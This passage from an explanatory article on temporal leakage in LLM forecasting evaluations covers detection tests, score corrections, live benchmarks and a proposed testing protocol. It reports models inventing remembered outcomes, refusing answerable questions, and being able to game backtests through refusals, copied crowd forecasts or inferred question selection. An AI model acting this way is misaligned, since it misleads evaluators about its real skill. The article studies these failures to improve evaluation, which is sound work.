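| Gain from one standard deviation more LAP, relative to the forecast's effect | 32% | 12% |
| Highest LAP after the cutoff | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.00001 |
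| Interaction after the cutoff | Not significant (t = 1.06) | Not significant (t = 1.35) |

For share prices, a one-step increase in the forecast is associated with a 0.141% higher return when LAP is 0 and 0.303% when LAP is 1. The recalled directions predicted returns only in the half of the sample with higher LAP.

LAP falls sharply at the cutoff. Before it, the model gave a direction with near certainty (LAP of at least 0.95) on about 23% of the company-days. In 2024, the year after Llama's stated cutoff, all 7,806 queries produced a LAP below 0.0001. The capital expenditure result is weaker, because only 2.1% of the observations before the cutoff have a LAP above 0.5 and the interaction is barely significant.

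### What a positive interaction leaves open

The missing interaction after the cutoff is weaker evidence than it seems, because LAP hardly varies there and the regression has almost nothing to estimate an interaction from. The headline forecasts did better in 2024, when a one-step increase in the forecast was associated with a return 0.436% higher, about twice the earlier effect, so an evaluator who only compared results before and after the cutoff would have seen no sign of leakage.

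Large price moves could also produce a positive interaction without any leakage. A model is more likely to remember a day when a share price moved a lot, and on such a day even a forecast based only on the headline is associated with a larger return. The company and date effects don't remove this problem, since one company can have unusually big news on an ordinary day for the market.

LAP also depends on the model accurately reporting what it can recall, as does a filter that drops questions whose outcomes the model reports knowing. If the model answers "unknown" about an outcome it could recall, LAP comes out too low. LAP can also come out too high. Asked whether Amazon's capital expenditure rose in the third quarter of 2020, Llama gave "up" a probability of about 0.97. Amazon's spending did rise, but a model that recalls only that the company expanded during the pandemic could give the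 same answer.

Another difficulty arises if an evaluator applies the regression to probabilities such as the Eastmere forecast. Let V be the variance of a model's honest forecasts and S their average squared error. If the honest forecasts are well calibrated and memory pulls them by w, the slope of outcomes on forecasts is

slope = (V + wS) / (V + w²S)

For example, V = 0.05 and S = 0.20 describe a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 on questions where half the events happen.

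| Pull of memory (w) | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.62 |
| 0.6 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Partial memory makes the forecasts too cautious, which raises the slope. Perfect memory makes every forecast equal the outcome, so the slope returns to 1, as it is for forecasts made without recall. A model that remembers some outcomes perfectly and others not at all could therefore pass the test. Gao, Jiang and Yan's proof assumes that the slope never falls as LAP rises, which excludes this case, and they advise checking the slope separately at different levels of LAP. Their forecasts have only three or five possible values, which makes the problem less likely because better recall of the direction raises the average return per step.

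### When memory misleads

Gao, Jiang and Yan assume that memory pulls forecasts towards the truth. Jia objects that leaked memory doesn't always make a model more accurate, so a test calibrated on one model may fail on another. *HindsightBench* includes a similar regression that replaces the return with whether each market call was correct. The interaction is −0.266 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (t = −2.03) and +0.254 for Kimi-K2.6 (t = 2.99).

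Jia's regression measures something different from the LAP test, so the opposite signs don't directly contradict it. The outcome in Jia's regression is correctness, so the interaction shows whether the link between recall and correctness differs between optimistic and pessimistic calls. Jia warns that the interaction's sign doesn't show whether memory raises or lowers accuracy overall. The Gemini result may also be due to chance. At most twelve models have a usable estimate, and in twelve independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one t-statistic that far from zero about 40% of the time.

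The date experiments in *HindsightBench* support the objection better. A date from a past crisis makes many models more pessimistic, even when the economic data come from another period. When Jia compared individual dates in four models, stating a date that the models recalled well didn't by itself make them more pessimistic. The increase was concentrated on dates that they recalled well and that fell in a crisis, so the models seem to apply a general memory of bad times. This can easily mislead them. For example, US share prices rose sharply in April 2020, one of Jia's crisis months.

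An interaction near zero doesn't rule out recall, because a model's memories may help on some questions and hurt on others, with no visible effect on average.

### Dating the claims in an explanation

LAP's regression needs many forecasts, but an evaluator may want to know whether one particular answer contains a leak. Zhang and colleagues' method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* can examine a single answer by splitting its explanation into dated claims. The software sorts the claims into nine types. Some types are always safe and others always count as leaked, so it searches for dates only for the rest. It treats vague dates cautiously, dating a claim about "2023" to 31 December 2023.

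Each claim then gets a weight, called a Shapley value, for its influence on the prediction. The software shows the model different selections of the claims and records how the prediction's score changes. A claim's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, over all the orders in which the claims could be added.

Suppose an explanation of the Eastmere forecast contains two claims. The first is that similar towns approved their tram lines, which people knew by November 2025. The second is that the council signed a construction contract in February 2026. Showing the first claim alone improves the score by 0.20, the second alone by 0.40, and both together by 0.45.

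- Weight of the earlier referendums: ½ × (0.20 + (0.45 − 0.40)) = 0.125
- Weight of the contract: ½ × (0.40 + (0.45 − 0.20)) = 0.325

The contract is a leak and has 0.325 of the total weight of 0.45, so the leaked share is 72%. The general formula uses the weights' absolute values because some weights can be negative. An explanation with 15 claims has 32,768 possible selections, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights from a sample of them.

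Their main test has 2,769 questions. All three models could have learned the answers to 1,942 of these in training, while the other 827 resolved after every model's stated cutoff. The results for Qwen3.5-35B are typical:

| Setup | Leaked share, older questions | Leaked share, newer questions | Brier score, older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% | 0.6% | 0.195 |
| Date instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.201 |
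| Date-limited web search | 13.1% | 16.7% | 0.146 |
| Date-limited search and claim checking | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.161 |

The newer questions give a false-alarm rate. Without search, leaked claims carry at most 0.6% of the weight in any of the three models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to invented events with late dates. With search, the share rises to between 16.7% and 18.5%. The models couldn't have learned those facts in training, so the facts must have come from pages that the date filter failed to exclude.

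Removing leaks lowers scores more on some tasks than on others. In one test, Qwen ranked five large US companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, as of 1 December 2019. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Qwen scored 0.704 with a date instruction and 0.602 after reviewing its own answer for leaks. On US Supreme Court cases, self-review lowered the score only from 0.815 to 0.813. The difference makes sense because nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic, whereas earlier rulings provide evidence about a court case.

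With search and claim checking, Qwen scored 0.613 on the share rankings. Leaked claims still had 12.2% of the weight, and the method can't count leaks that the model never writes down, so Zhang and colleagues are too generous when they describe this result as what an honest analyst could have produced before the pandemic.

Suppose the model remembers the Eastmere approval but mentions only the earlier referendums. The software finds one claim, dates it correctly and reports a leaked share of zero. Running the model without the claim doesn't expose the memory either. The claims' weights add up to the score with all the claims minus the score with none, and the model has the same memory in both cases, so whatever the memory contributes to both scores cancels out. The claim-checking system can also miss leaked knowledge, because it passes only approved claims to the final prompt but the model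 that reads them still has the later events in its parameters.

### Correcting the score

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie try to estimate how much leakage improved a whole backtest. They define inflation as the difference between the Brier score that the model would have got honestly and the one it got, averaged over questions that resolved before its cutoff. The corrected score is

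adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + inflation

Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, a model's measured score shows only that the inflation is between 0 and 1 minus that score. If a model scores 0.15, its inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85, and testing it on more questions doesn't narrow the range.

One way to separate recall from forecasting is to compare a model's Brier scores on questions that resolved just before and just after a known training cutoff. Accuracy from forecasting alone should change gradually over time, while recall of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so the size of a sudden jump in the Brier score there measures the effect of recall. This works only for questions close to the cutoff, unless the evaluator also makes an assumption about how forecasting accuracy would have changed further back.

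The other way uses a second model as a control. It must have learned none of the outcomes, and its honest accuracy must change over time in the same way as the tested model's. Take these invented Brier scores:

| | Before the tested model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Control model | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The control's score rises by 0.02 on the newer questions, so the evaluator attributes 0.02 of the tested model's change to harder questions and more outdated knowledge. The remaining 0.05 is the estimated inflation, and the adjusted score is 0.20. The control can be a worse forecaster overall, but it must respond to the age of the questions in the same way. A weak model may know too little about recent events to lose much accuracy on newer questions, which makes the estimated inflation too large. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5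 as the control with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, one estimate that had not been significantly above zero rose to 0.055.

They also asked the same question in many wordings and checked whether the averaged forecasts were too cautious, as partial memory should make them. This test can detect leakage but can't measure it, and it misses perfect memory for the reason given in the slope example. It also failed a planned reliability check on data from frontier models.

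### Planting leaks to test the correction

Nobody knows the true inflation of a commercial model, so Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen base model in which they could measure it. Each copy's training data had 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents gave the outcomes for one copy but omitted them for the other. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

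The first copy's advantage in Brier score grew with the number of documents reporting a question's outcome. It was about zero with no documents, 0.01 with one, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

The estimates detected the planted leakage but exaggerated its size. Both the jump at the artificial cutoff and the comparison with the clean copy gave 0.052, while the true average inflation was 0.024. The planted documents also affected other questions. Because 83% of the outcomes in those documents were "no", the first copy learned to lean towards "no", which made it less accurate after the cutoff. If its measured score had been 0.15, the correction would have given 0.202, when the score without leakage was 0.174. Even with an almost ideal control model, the correction can be twice as large as it should be.

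The method mostly found no inflation in frontier models. Five models had done better on the older questions, but none showed significant inflation after the comparison with GPT-5. The tests could have missed inflation below 0.046 in the best case and 0.098 in the worst, and inflation of that size is enough to change a ranking of forecasters.

GPT-5.5 was the exception, with a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts with those that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. The evidence is suggestive, but only 60 of the questions came before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant jump of 0.034. Zhang and Stadie treat the result as a sign of leakage near the cutoff and don't use it to correct GPT-5.5's whole score.

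### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed | What it can detect | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall question | The model's answers and the true outcomes | Outcomes the model can reproduce | A single outcome, but a failure to recall proves nothing |
| Lookahead Propensity | Token probabilities (or many repeated answers), forecasts and outcomes | Forecasts that are more informative where the model claims to remember | A set of forecasts |
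| Changing the date on the same data | Prompts and answers | Answers that depend on memories of a period, whether or not they improve accuracy | A set of answers |
| Dating and weighting claims | A written explanation, repeated runs and web search | Leaked facts that the model writes down | A single answer |
| Jump at a known cutoff | Dated forecasts on both sides of a reliable cutoff | Net leakage near the cutoff | A set of forecasts |
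| Clean control model | The same, plus a suitable second model | Average inflation before the cutoff | A set of forecasts |
| Different wordings of a question | Many repeated answers and leak-free questions for calibration | Partial memory, but not perfect memory | A set of forecasts |

An average correction for a set of forecasts can't correct a single forecast, because inflation varies with the difficulty of the question. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted documents, inflation at the highest dose was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. An average correction would probably be too small for the Eastmere vote if it was a close call, and too large if everyone expected approval.

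## Designing a test that a misjudged cutoff cannot spoil

Correcting a score for leakage afterwards is imprecise, so it is safer to ask about outcomes the model can't have learned. There are several ways to do this, but each takes time, reduces the number of usable questions or prevents the evaluator from testing a capable model. They also mostly deal with what the model knows. A model that is wrong about where its knowledge ends can still refuse a question or invent a result in a test with no leakage.

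### Questions nobody can answer yet

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains only questions about events that are still undecided when the forecasts are due. A new set of 1,000 questions comes out every two weeks, drawn from nine sources that include prediction markets and economic statistics, and developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. No training data can contain the outcomes, so it doesn't matter whether the stated cutoff is right.

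A live test can be slow to give results, since some of the questions run for ten years. Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can do well on this measure by looking up the crowd's number online. A later model also can't take the same live test under the same conditions, because web pages and search results keep changing, according to *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

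Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, run a live test called Prophet Arena on events from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model gets the same news sources and market prices, so differences in search skill don't affect the ranking. The researchers discard forecasts made within three hours of resolution, when accuracy depends mostly on having the latest news. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 had seen the market's prices, so the near-tie doesn't show that it could match the market without them. Sports made up 76% of the events, which limits what the result shows about forecasting elections or wars. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) makes a similar criticism of ForecastBench, where some questions concern chess players' ratings.

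A model can't recall the outcome of a live question, but it can still make one up and present it as a memory. Yang and colleagues also asked models about 100 Kalshi events from before their cutoffs. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was wrong. Many of these questions asked for a figure on a single day, such as the highest temperature in Miami. A model that makes up a past temperature could presumably also make up the result of a vote that it wrongly treats as over.

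Material in the prompt can also cause the mistake. Levy gave models news summaries written by another model. One question was whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025, and the summary, written that October, stated that the market would already have resolved to "yes". The tested model answered 100%, while the market price was close to zero. In a note added in October 2026, Levy explains that this wasn't temporal leakage, because the market had access to the same news. The summary had misreported what happened.

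Models can also refuse questions about the future even when they have the information to answer. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, asked Llama 3.1 8B about invented events set between 2030 and 2035. The model declined to answer 72.5% of the time, even with the relevant facts in the prompt. It is a small model from 2024, and the study doesn't isolate the future dates as the cause of the refusals.

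ForecastBench's scoring can hide such refusals. If a model gives no forecast on a market question, Karger and colleagues fill in the crowd's forecast, so that nobody gains an advantage by copying it from the market's website. For questions from statistical series, they fill in 0.5. A model that forecasts worse than the crowd on market questions would therefore improve its score by refusing to answer them. They report that the top models answered every question, so this hasn't affected the top of the ranking.

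### Questions from after the release

A backtest can protect against recall as well as a live test does if it uses only events from after the model's release, because news of those events can enter the weights only through further training. This rule works even for DeepSeek-V3.2, for which *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* lists no published cutoff. It depends on the provider not replacing the weights under the same name, so the evaluator should record the exact version.

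Later facts can still reach the model through the prompt. A developer can add recent news to the system prompt, as Anthropic reportedly did with the 2025 inauguration, and a search tool can fetch the answer itself. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. In a forecasting experiment, the Brier score was 0.24 with the leak-free pages and 0.10 with the pages that revealed or nearly revealed the answer.

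Ma and colleagues add a second filter. Another model reads each search result, without seeing the question, and removes anything that appears to come from after the limit. An audit put the remaining leakage at 1.37% of results. That is low for a single result, but each forecast can draw on four searches with five results each. If leaks were spread evenly, the chance of at least one among 20 results would be

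1 − (1 − 0.0137)²⁰ ≈ 0.24

The real share of affected forecasts is probably lower, because leaks tend to cluster on the same questions. Paleka and colleagues note that such filters can also make a model look better than it is. An article updated after the event may originally have pointed towards the wrong outcome, and filtering it out removes misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have seen.

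The release-date rule discards events from the months between the end of training and the release, and it also makes the evaluator wait for enough new events to happen.

### A margin after the cutoff

An evaluator who can't spare those months can start from the stated cutoff and add a buffer. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses a 31-day buffer and treats a cutoff of "December 2023" as the last day of that month. Paleka and colleagues suggest a few months. The longer buffer looks wiser, because in the FinCutBench tests GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge reached its low point in June 2026, about four months after its stated cutoff. But developers now release models sooner after training, so a buffer of a few months may save no time over starting at the release date. For Claude Opus 5, a two-month buffer from the end of May 2026 runs past its release on 24 July.

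*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* recommends measuring the cutoff instead, on the same kind of fact as the test, and adding a margin for error. This can make many more questions usable, because the measured cutoff may be earlier than the stated one. Llama 3.3's recall of financial figures, for example, fell to chance ten quarters before its stated cutoff. But the model still knew news from much of that period, and knowing a headline about falling share prices helps it answer a question about a share price even if it can't recall the exact figure. So if the measured cutoff is later than the stated one, that is a good reason to start the test later, but an earlier measured cutoff is a poor reason to start before the stated date.

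Whichever date the evaluator chooses, models with different cutoffs will qualify for different questions. Ma and colleagues admit a question for a model only if

stated cutoff ≤ forecast date < resolution date

and they log the rest as excluded, with the reason, instead of marking them wrong. To rank two models, the evaluator then needs questions that both can take.

### Models trained only on older text

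A developer can train a model only on text from before a fixed date, instead of moving the questions. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models whose training data ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. Their fine-tuning examples also come from documents of the right year, which keeps later facts out of post-training. An evaluator could test the 2014 model with forecasting questions about elections in the following decade.

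However, these models have too little knowledge and reasoning ability. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested eleven models from three such families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models often picked the first option regardless of the question, so Qian and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the candidate answers. Accuracy was 27% to 29% on facts from before the cutoffs and 25% to 28% on later facts, where guessing would give about 27%. The largest difference between the two periods was 4 percentage points, and every interval for the difference included zero. The models had memorized so few exact figures that the test couldn't detect where their training data ended, so these results aren't evidence that the data included later text.

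*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports larger models of this kind, with up to 4 billion parameters, whose language comprehension approaches that of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They are still far behind the models people want to evaluate. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe the accuracy of their dated models as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable without leakage. If a frontier model does better on the same questions about past events, the bound doesn't show how much of its lead comes from skill and how much from memory.

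A family of dated models can at least show how much leakage matters for models of its size. On share returns, *DatedGPT* reports that models whose training data covered the outcome period gained an extra 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation.

### Events that never happened

Evaluators can control what a model has read more precisely by inventing the events. Zheng and colleagues wrote 41 networks of connected facts about fictional events from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup. People checked them for consistency and edited about 35% of the entries. No model has read about these events until somebody trains it on them. Zheng and colleagues used the networks to study how models absorb new facts. An evaluator could also train one copy of a model with the result of an invented election and another copy without it, much as Zhang and Stadie did with real questions.

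Using invented events settles what was in the training data but can't measure forecasting skill. If a model gives an invented candidate a 70% chance of winning, the only outcome to score it against is the one the author chose. Invented events are more useful for studying recall, refusals and false recall. Training a model on them requires access to its weights.

An easier version of the test for closed models is to ask about past events that never took place, such as the Eastmere vote. No such town exists, so any result a model reports from memory is a false recall.

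### When the choice of questions gives away the answer

Even if a model has never seen the outcomes, a backtest can suffer from logical leakage, which means the model can infer an answer from the fact that the question can already be graded. In the earlier example about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday, the answer had to be "no". Paleka and colleagues also cite the opposite case, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" This question can resolve to "yes" at any time but to "no" only at the deadline, so if it appears in a backtest today, the answer is "yes". Live questions avoid this problem because nobody can grade them yet.

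Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions like the one about Sudan, and ten of the events have happened so far. The evaluator keeps only the ten resolved questions, all with the answer "yes". A forecaster who honestly gave each event a 30% chance gets a score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If a model works out how the evaluator chose the questions, it answers 100% every time and gets a score of 0, which is the best possible.

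Paleka and colleagues found a second dataset in which at least 10% of the questions needed no forecasting for this reason, compared with at least 3.8% in the first. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.20 could answer a tenth of the questions perfectly without forecasting, its score would improve to 0.18. They don't show that any model has exploited this. They recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could by now have confirmed either answer, which in practice means waiting for the deadline to pass.

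Questions written from later news have a related flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the detail makes "yes" more likely. Even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on yes/no questions from this dataset.

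A model can exploit logical leakage only if it knows roughly when the test takes place. On a live question, stating today's date is useful because the model then knows that the event is still to come. In a backtest, the model can infer from today's date that a question about 2036 must have resolved early. A backtest prompt should therefore give the date of the forecast instead. Software may still insert the real date into the system prompt, so the evaluator has to set the date there too.

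### A protocol for one model and 200 questions

Suppose an evaluator tests Claude Opus 5 on 1 December 2026, using 100 questions that have resolved and 100 that are still open. Parts of the following protocol have been tried, but the combination is a proposal.

| Step | Tested or in use | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Use only forecast dates after the release | Paleka and colleagues recommend the release date as a bound on knowledge | Applying it to the forecast date as well as the outcome |
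| Keep questions that could have resolved either way | Paleka and colleagues recommend it | – |
| State the question, its rules and the forecast date | In use in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* | Leaving out any stated cutoff |
| Ask for recall and forecast separately | Tested on financial facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* | Using both prompts on the same news questions |
| Add old and invented events as controls | – | The whole step |
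| Count refusals separately | In use in *OracleProto* | Reporting the score both with and without them |
| Vary the date | Tested on knowledge, mathematics and economic data | Testing it on yes/no forecasts |
| Publish settings and answers | Part of the design of *OracleProto* | Publishing a fingerprint of the live forecasts |

The resolved half of the questions have deadlines between 1 September and 30 November, and the open half around 31 December. Every forecast is made 30 days ahead, so the earliest forecast date is 2 August, nine days after the model's release. If the evaluator checked only that the outcome came after the release, the model might still have learned of a poll from after the forecast date. All the questions should come from people who wrote them before the event. To measure difficulty, the evaluator also saves the crowd's forecast for each question on the forecast date,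 but doesn't show it to the model.

The evaluator turns search off and writes the system prompt. A typical question, followed by its resolution rules, is: "Today is 2 September 2026. Will the voters approve the tram line on 2 October 2026? Give a probability between 0 and 1." For the half of the questions that have already resolved, the stated date is false, but the model has no later knowledge to ignore, so the failure of as-of instructions that Li and colleagues found doesn't matter here. The prompt doesn't mention a cutoff because a stated cutoff can change what the model claims to know.

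**Recall.** After collecting the forecasts, the evaluator asks the model in a new conversation whether it remembers each event. The evaluator can use the recall prompt from Bhaskara and colleagues, which requires at least two checkable details for every event the model claims to remember. None of the 200 outcomes can be in the weights, so every claim to remember one is a false recall, even if the model states the outcome correctly. The evaluator can then compare the model's forecasts on the falsely recalled events with its forecasts on the rest.

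The test applies the same recall prompt to 50 well-known events from 2024 and 2025 and to 50 invented ones. If the model denies knowing many of the real events, its denials about other events are weak evidence that it doesn't know them. The invented events show how readily it claims to recall events that never happened. Fifty is a small sample, since a model that falsely recalls none of them could still have a false-recall rate of up to about 6%.

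**Refusals.** The evaluator records refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong forecasts, then reports the Brier score twice, once on the answered questions and once with 0.5 for each refusal. Suppose that the model refuses 20 questions and scores 0.18 on the other 180:

(180 × 0.18 + 20 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.187

If the evaluator filled in a crowd forecast that scored 0.10 on those 20 questions, the total would be 0.172, and the refusals would look like forecasting skill. The evaluator can check whether the model had a useful forecast to give by asking the refused questions again and requiring a probability.

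**Date variations.** Each version of the prompt runs three times, because answers can vary between runs.

| Date in the prompt | Resolved half | Open half |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast date | Yes | Yes (it is also the real date) |
| One day later | Yes | Yes |
| No date | Yes | Yes |
| The real date, 1 December | Yes | – |

That makes 2,100 forecasts, plus 300 recall questions. The one-day shift measures how much the probabilities move for no good reason. The real date shows that the event is over, but the model still has no record of the result, so its probability should move no more than it did with the one-day shift. If many forecasts jump towards 0 or 1, the model is probably inventing results. A general drift towards 0 suggests that the model is treating the missing record as evidence that nothing happened.

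Two hundred questions are enough to detect such shifts but not small differences in skill. If the Brier scores of single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, their average has a standard error of 0.25/√200 ≈ 0.018. The difference between the two halves' averages has a standard error of about 0.035. Comparing two dates on the same questions is more precise. If the change in score per question has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average change over all 200 has a standard error of about 0.007. These figures assume independent questions, so the evaluator should avoid a dozen that all depend on one election.

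The evaluator publishes the model version, the full text of every prompt (including any date that software added), the settings, the questions with their dates, and all raw answers. The evaluator withholds only the invented events, because a later model could learn them from the published test. The results should include each half's Brier score next to the crowd's, the refusal rate, the false-recall rate and the effect of each date. On 1 December, before any open questions resolve, the evaluator also posts a cryptographic hash of the live forecasts, a short code that would no longer match the forecasts if anyone changed them.
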